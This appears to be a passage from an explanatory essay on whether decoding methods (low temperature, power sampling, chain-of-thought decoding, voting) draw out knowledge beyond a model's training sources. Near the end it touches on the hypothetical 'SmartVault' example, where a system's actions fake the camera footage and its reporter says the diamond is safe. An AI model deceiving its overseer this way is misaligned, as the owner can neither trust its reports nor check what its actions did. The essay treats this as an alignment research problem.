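In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in records of chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. Each model had 50 million weights and was given neither the board nor the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength. A model lost the game if it failed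 to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a level of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them, so the 1000 model played far better than its sources. Neither model beat its sources at a temperature of 1, and the 1500 model did not beat its sources at any temperature.

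Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as a model earning a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its training data. They prove that sampling at a temperature of 1 cannot achieve this if every expert faces the same situations equally often. A perfectly trained model then reproduces the average of the experts' choices, so it earns the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's. Lowering the temperature changes this by favouring the choice the experts make most often, much as a vote would.

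A weak player often plays sensibly for many moves and then blunders. If different players blunder in different ways, each particular blunder is rare and a low temperature removes it. Across 100 games by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The gain was more than 5 percentage points in some positions but small in most.

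Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed because its training games were less varied. The stronger players' moves were more alike in common positions, which left less noise to remove. They say a 1000-rated player may resemble a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only three sets of games, but the gains did stop at an ordinary human level. They add that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

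### Scattered and shared errors

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and 40% of people give the right one. If the others split evenly over the three wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 20%. A model that has learned these proportions will always be right under greedy decoding, although most people are wrong. If the other 60% all make the same mistake instead, greedy decoding will always be wrong, even though just as many people know the answer.

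| Decoding | Chance of being right, errors scattered | Chance of being right, errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

The popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA are errors that many people share, and so is the mistake in the robbed vault example. Everyone who watches the faked footage sees the same false evidence, so asking more people does not help.

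*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the mechanism in a fictional world where the researchers knew every fact and controlled what each simulated expert believed. In one experiment, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

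A model can answer correctly even when most people share an error, if the people who know the answer write more. If ten specialists know the answer, 90 other people share a misconception, and everyone writes one sentence on the subject, 90% of the text is wrong. If each specialist writes ten sentences instead, the 100 correct sentences outnumber the 90 wrong ones, and greedy decoding gives the right answer. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and those experts wrote mainly about what they knew. This probably explains much of the range of a modern chatbot's knowledge, but it requires at least one group of people who know the truth and write it down.

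Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, but no expert knew both facts. A model with 1 billion weights learned almost all the separate facts but correctly answered only 34% of the combined questions, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it correctly answered over 60%.

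This case comes closer to knowledge that nobody has stated. The model had both halves of the answer but often failed to combine them. Extra text helped, just as thinking helped with facts that models could not recall directly. But anyone who has both halves can check the result. Abreu and colleagues do not cover the discovery of entirely new skills, which would be closer to the case of a predictor that models physics unknown to any human.

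### Abilities that default decoding hides

A low temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose sharpening the probabilities of whole texts instead. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a complete text $x$, their method aims to sample from the power distribution

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. An example adapted from theirs shows the difference. Suppose a model can write only three texts, "ab" with a probability of 0.40 and "ba" and "bb" with 0.30 each. The first token is "b" with a probability of 0.60, so greedy decoding starts with "b" and ends with one of the less probable texts. With $\alpha$ at 4, the text "ab" has a weight of $0.40^4 = 0.0256$, and the two texts that start with "b" have a combined weight of $2 \times 0.30^4 = 0.0162$. The power distribution therefore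 starts with "a" about 61% of the time, whereas sampling each token at the equivalent temperature of 0.25 does so only 16% of the time.

In a mathematics problem, the token "b" might begin a quick guess that can continue in many mediocre ways, while "a" begins one solid solution. Computing $\pi$ exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then repeatedly picks a random earlier position and rewrites the text from there. It always keeps a rewrite that improves the weighted score, and keeps one that lowers it with a probability set by the ratio of the scores. After ten such steps, it moves on to the next block. For typical answers to competition problems, the model generates almost nine times as many tokens as usual.

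The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. The last row shows the same model after reinforcement learning, which trained it by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
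| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |

Power sampling nearly matches the extra training in mathematics and beats it in programming. On the first three tests, a low temperature alone produces roughly two-thirds of the gain over ordinary sampling, so power sampling itself adds only the remaining third. Still, the weights did not change, so the model could clearly do more than ordinary sampling revealed.

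Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, obtained a similar result by changing only the first token of the answer. Their method takes the ten most probable first tokens and continues each one greedily. In one problem, a glass costs \$5, every second glass costs 60% of that price, and a customer wants 16 glasses. PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, answers \$60 under greedy decoding, and several of the other paths give the same answer. The path that starts with the tenth most probable token works through the calculation and reaches the correct answer, \$64.

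To find such paths without knowing the answer, Wang and Zhou measure how decisively the model writes the final answer. For an answer of $n$ tokens the measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

where $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the two most probable tokens at step $t$. In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.994 for \$64 and below 0.06 for every \$60 answer that they list. On the full GSM8K test, this chain-of-thought decoding raised the model's accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%. A majority vote over ten ordinary samples reached only 40.6%, because the reasoned answers were too rare to win.

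The next table compares ways of choosing among the ten paths. The year task is to determine whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

| Choice of path | First 100 GSM8K problems | Year task |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one path | 44% | 57% |
| Most probable path | 37% | 55% |
| Most probable path, adjusted for length | 51% | 57% |
| Highest $\Delta$ | 72% | 95% |

Choosing the most probable text worked less well here than greedy decoding, while Karan and Du found that more probable texts were more often right. The two results are compatible because the paths differ greatly in length, and a short wrong answer can easily have a higher probability than a long correct one. But the probabilities alone could not have shown which signal to trust for which task. Wang and Zhou chose $\Delta$ after seeing how it performed on problems with known answers, and Karan and Du used the same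 method to find that 4 was a good value for $\alpha$.

Neither power sampling nor chain-of-thought decoding is reliable everywhere. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) states that power sampling assumes continuations to which the model assigns higher probability are more likely to be correct. *Power-SMC* (2026) approximates power sampling's target distribution 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. On harder competition problems, however, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that power sampling gave Qwen3-4B-Base no clear advantage over greedy decoding and raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Chain-of-thought decoding also helped less as problems grew longer. On a coin-tracking task, it raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips but only from 48% to 55% with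 four.

Karan and Du suggest that their method could work beyond easily verified subjects, because it runs without an answer key. Their evidence is AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares responses to everyday requests. The gains are small, and Phi-3.5-mini did slightly better with a low temperature than with power sampling. The judging model can also overlook errors, as human raters do. In the robbed vault, where the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, power sampling with an $\alpha$ of 4 would raise that probability above 0.9999. The gap $\Delta$ would be 0.90 in both scenes, so it would not reveal the theft either.

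### Agreement without a checker

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether taking more samples can make models more truthful when no program can check the answer. They used five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion weights and took 25 samples per question. The yes-or-no questions covered common sense, general facts, expert subjects and events after the models' training data ended. None of five ways of combining the answers consistently beat a single sample.

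On the expert questions, accuracy was 5.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The sample was small, but errors on this scale mean that the models tended to choose the same wrong answers. One of the five rules picks the answer that is more popular than the respondents predicted. This can identify the correct answer when a few experts know that the crowd is wrong. Reversing that rule gave 80% accuracy on the expert questions and roughly chance accuracy on the other sets. As with contrasts between layers, whether the signal pointed toward or away from the correct answer depended on the questions.

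Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that models were better at predicting what other models would answer than at identifying the truth, which is how a human simulator would behave if it simulated other models instead of humans. All methods performed at chance on forecasting, but this is weaker evidence because the models may have had no knowledge of the events to elicit.

A checker that discards wrong answers only partly explains why repeated sampling works in mathematics, since a majority vote uses no checker. Wang and Zhou prompted PaLM-2 Large to reason step by step and found that a majority vote over ten samples raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 75.1% to 85.3%. Errors on a math problem can be split among many wrong numbers, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every error is a vote for it. Asking the vault's reporter for a "yes" or "no" therefore removes the chance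 that errors will be split among different answers.

Models may choose the same wrong answer even when a question offers several. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the chance that all models agree on one wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect those errors.

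### Better moves and honest explanations

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, lowering the temperature improved the models' chess moves, whose quality can be judged by the results of games. The models were not asked for claims about the position, such as "White is winning because the black king cannot escape". One model seems to represent something about who is winning, since a map of its last hidden states separated positions whose outcome was already settled from openings, but it outputs only the next move.

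Suppose the training data had also included comments written by the same weak players. If the players made different mistakes, greedy decoding would improve the comments as it improved the moves. But if players at that level always overlook a certain defence, most of them will say the position is won, and so will the model. The model might still choose moves that guard against the defence. It would then be acting on information that its comments contradict, which is close to what Christiano and colleagues mean by latent knowledge.

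The example with four answers also shows that decoding can make a model more accurate without making it more honest. At a temperature of 1, the model answers like a randomly chosen person and is right 40% of the time. Under greedy decoding, it always gives the most popular answer, which is correct when people's errors are spread across the wrong answers, so its accuracy rises to 100%. At both settings, the model reports what people say, and the procedure doesn't use what the model itself has worked out.

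Better performance could make the SmartVault's reporting problem worse. A decoding method that found more effective sequences of actions would also find more effective ways to make the footage look good, and the owner would have no better way to ask what those actions did.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a checker can sometimes replace trust in the reporter. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The release was not a decoding experiment and does not attribute the results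 to a decoding rule.

Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. A proof with a gap fails the check, so the reader does not have to ask whether the model was honest, understood the theorem or was imitating mathematicians. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

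An automatic checker also makes decoding more powerful. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a valid proof, then 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and a proof checker such as Lean can identify it. The decoding method then only has to make a valid proof likely enough to appear among the attempts.

Some of the manuscripts have no Lean version, though OpenAI promises to add more Lean versions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that verification varies and that proofs without a formal check may contain errors. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve approximately. Mathematicians have not confirmed it, and expert review of a major result can take months or years. Readers of the manuscripts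 without Lean versions depend on human checking, which is slow but has a settled standard for success.

OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that a summary describes how the model found the proof, so a proof could pass even if its summary were false. Formal proof also can't settle most questions about the vault, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, because they are about the physical world.

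### Unknown facts and stronger models

If the formally checked proofs settle problems that were open, they show that a model can go beyond answers people already have, and that people can sometimes check such answers. Elicitation becomes difficult when an answer is both unknown and uncheckable, and the decoding experiments include no such cases. Wang and Zhou's confidence measure, $\Delta$, tracks correctness on school mathematics, where careful working usually leads to the right number. On a subject where the training text shares an error, careful working may lead to that error with high confidence. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models' stated confidence followed the expected level of agreement about as closely as it followed accuracy. Stated confidence differs from $\Delta$, but this result is a reason to doubt that a signal tested on known facts will track correctness elsewhere.

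The results also may not extend to stronger models. Most of the experiments used open-weight models with tens of billions of parameters or fewer, and the chess models were smaller. Later training may already provide the gains that decoding would add. For Mistral-7B, chain-of-thought decoding added 15.2 points on GSM8K before instruction tuning and 7.0 points afterwards. Wang and Zhou explain that instruction tuning moves most of the paths that contain reasoning into the model's first few choices, which leaves less for a decoding method to recover.

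The remaining errors may also become harder to detect or cancel out by voting as models improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cites research by Goel and colleagues which found that language models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. Their answers can still improve, because stronger models make fewer mistakes.

### Testing whether internal signals persist

An optimist can accept these limits and still expect the useful signals inside models to survive, or even grow clearer, in more capable models. In support of this view, chain-of-thought decoding added 10 to 30 points on GSM8K across several sizes of PaLM-2. On the year task, greedy decoding stayed near chance as the models grew, while chain-of-thought decoding became almost perfect at the larger sizes. In quirky models, probes trained on easy questions mostly generalized to harder ones. Such signals could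 plausibly persist because a larger model can connect more of its training text, so a popular error is more likely to conflict with other things it has learned.

The same growth would also give the model a better picture of what people believe, and the existing experiments cannot show which effect is stronger. A fictional world like the one Abreu and colleagues built could help researchers compare the two. They would write training text in which every simulated author holds certain false beliefs, for example about which mountain a river flows from. Other texts, such as records of floods and shipments, would imply the true answer without stating it. The researchers would then train models of several sizes on the same text.

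Before testing any decoding method, the experimenters would ask each model to predict floods that depend on the river's real source, to check that it had worked out the truth. They would choose all settings, including layers, temperature and $\alpha$, using only facts that the text's authors get right. They would then ask about the shared errors. As a control, some of these errors should have no contrary evidence anywhere in the text. The table shows the answers each kind of method should produce.

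| Behaviour of the method | Authors are right | Authors are wrong, text implies the truth | Authors are wrong, no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what the model has worked out | True | True | False |
| Repeats the authors' view | True | False | False |
| Penalises popular answers | Often false | Sometimes true | Sometimes true |

The control matters because a method that gives true answers without any evidence for them must get them by luck or by rejecting popular answers. Researchers should also test a probe trained on the same easy facts. If the probe improved with model size but the decoding methods did not, the signals would still be there, but token scores would be a poor way to reach them. If both increasingly repeated the authors' errors, even though the models predicted the floods correctly, the optimist's case would be much weaker.

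Even a good result would leave some doubt. A model might answer correctly by simulating an unusually careful author who had read all the records, although no such author appears in its training text. The facts would also be easy to put into words, and the largest model tested would still be one that researchers could train on an invented world. But the settings would at least have been tested on errors that everyone in the training data shared, which is impossible with any of the benchmarks of public facts.
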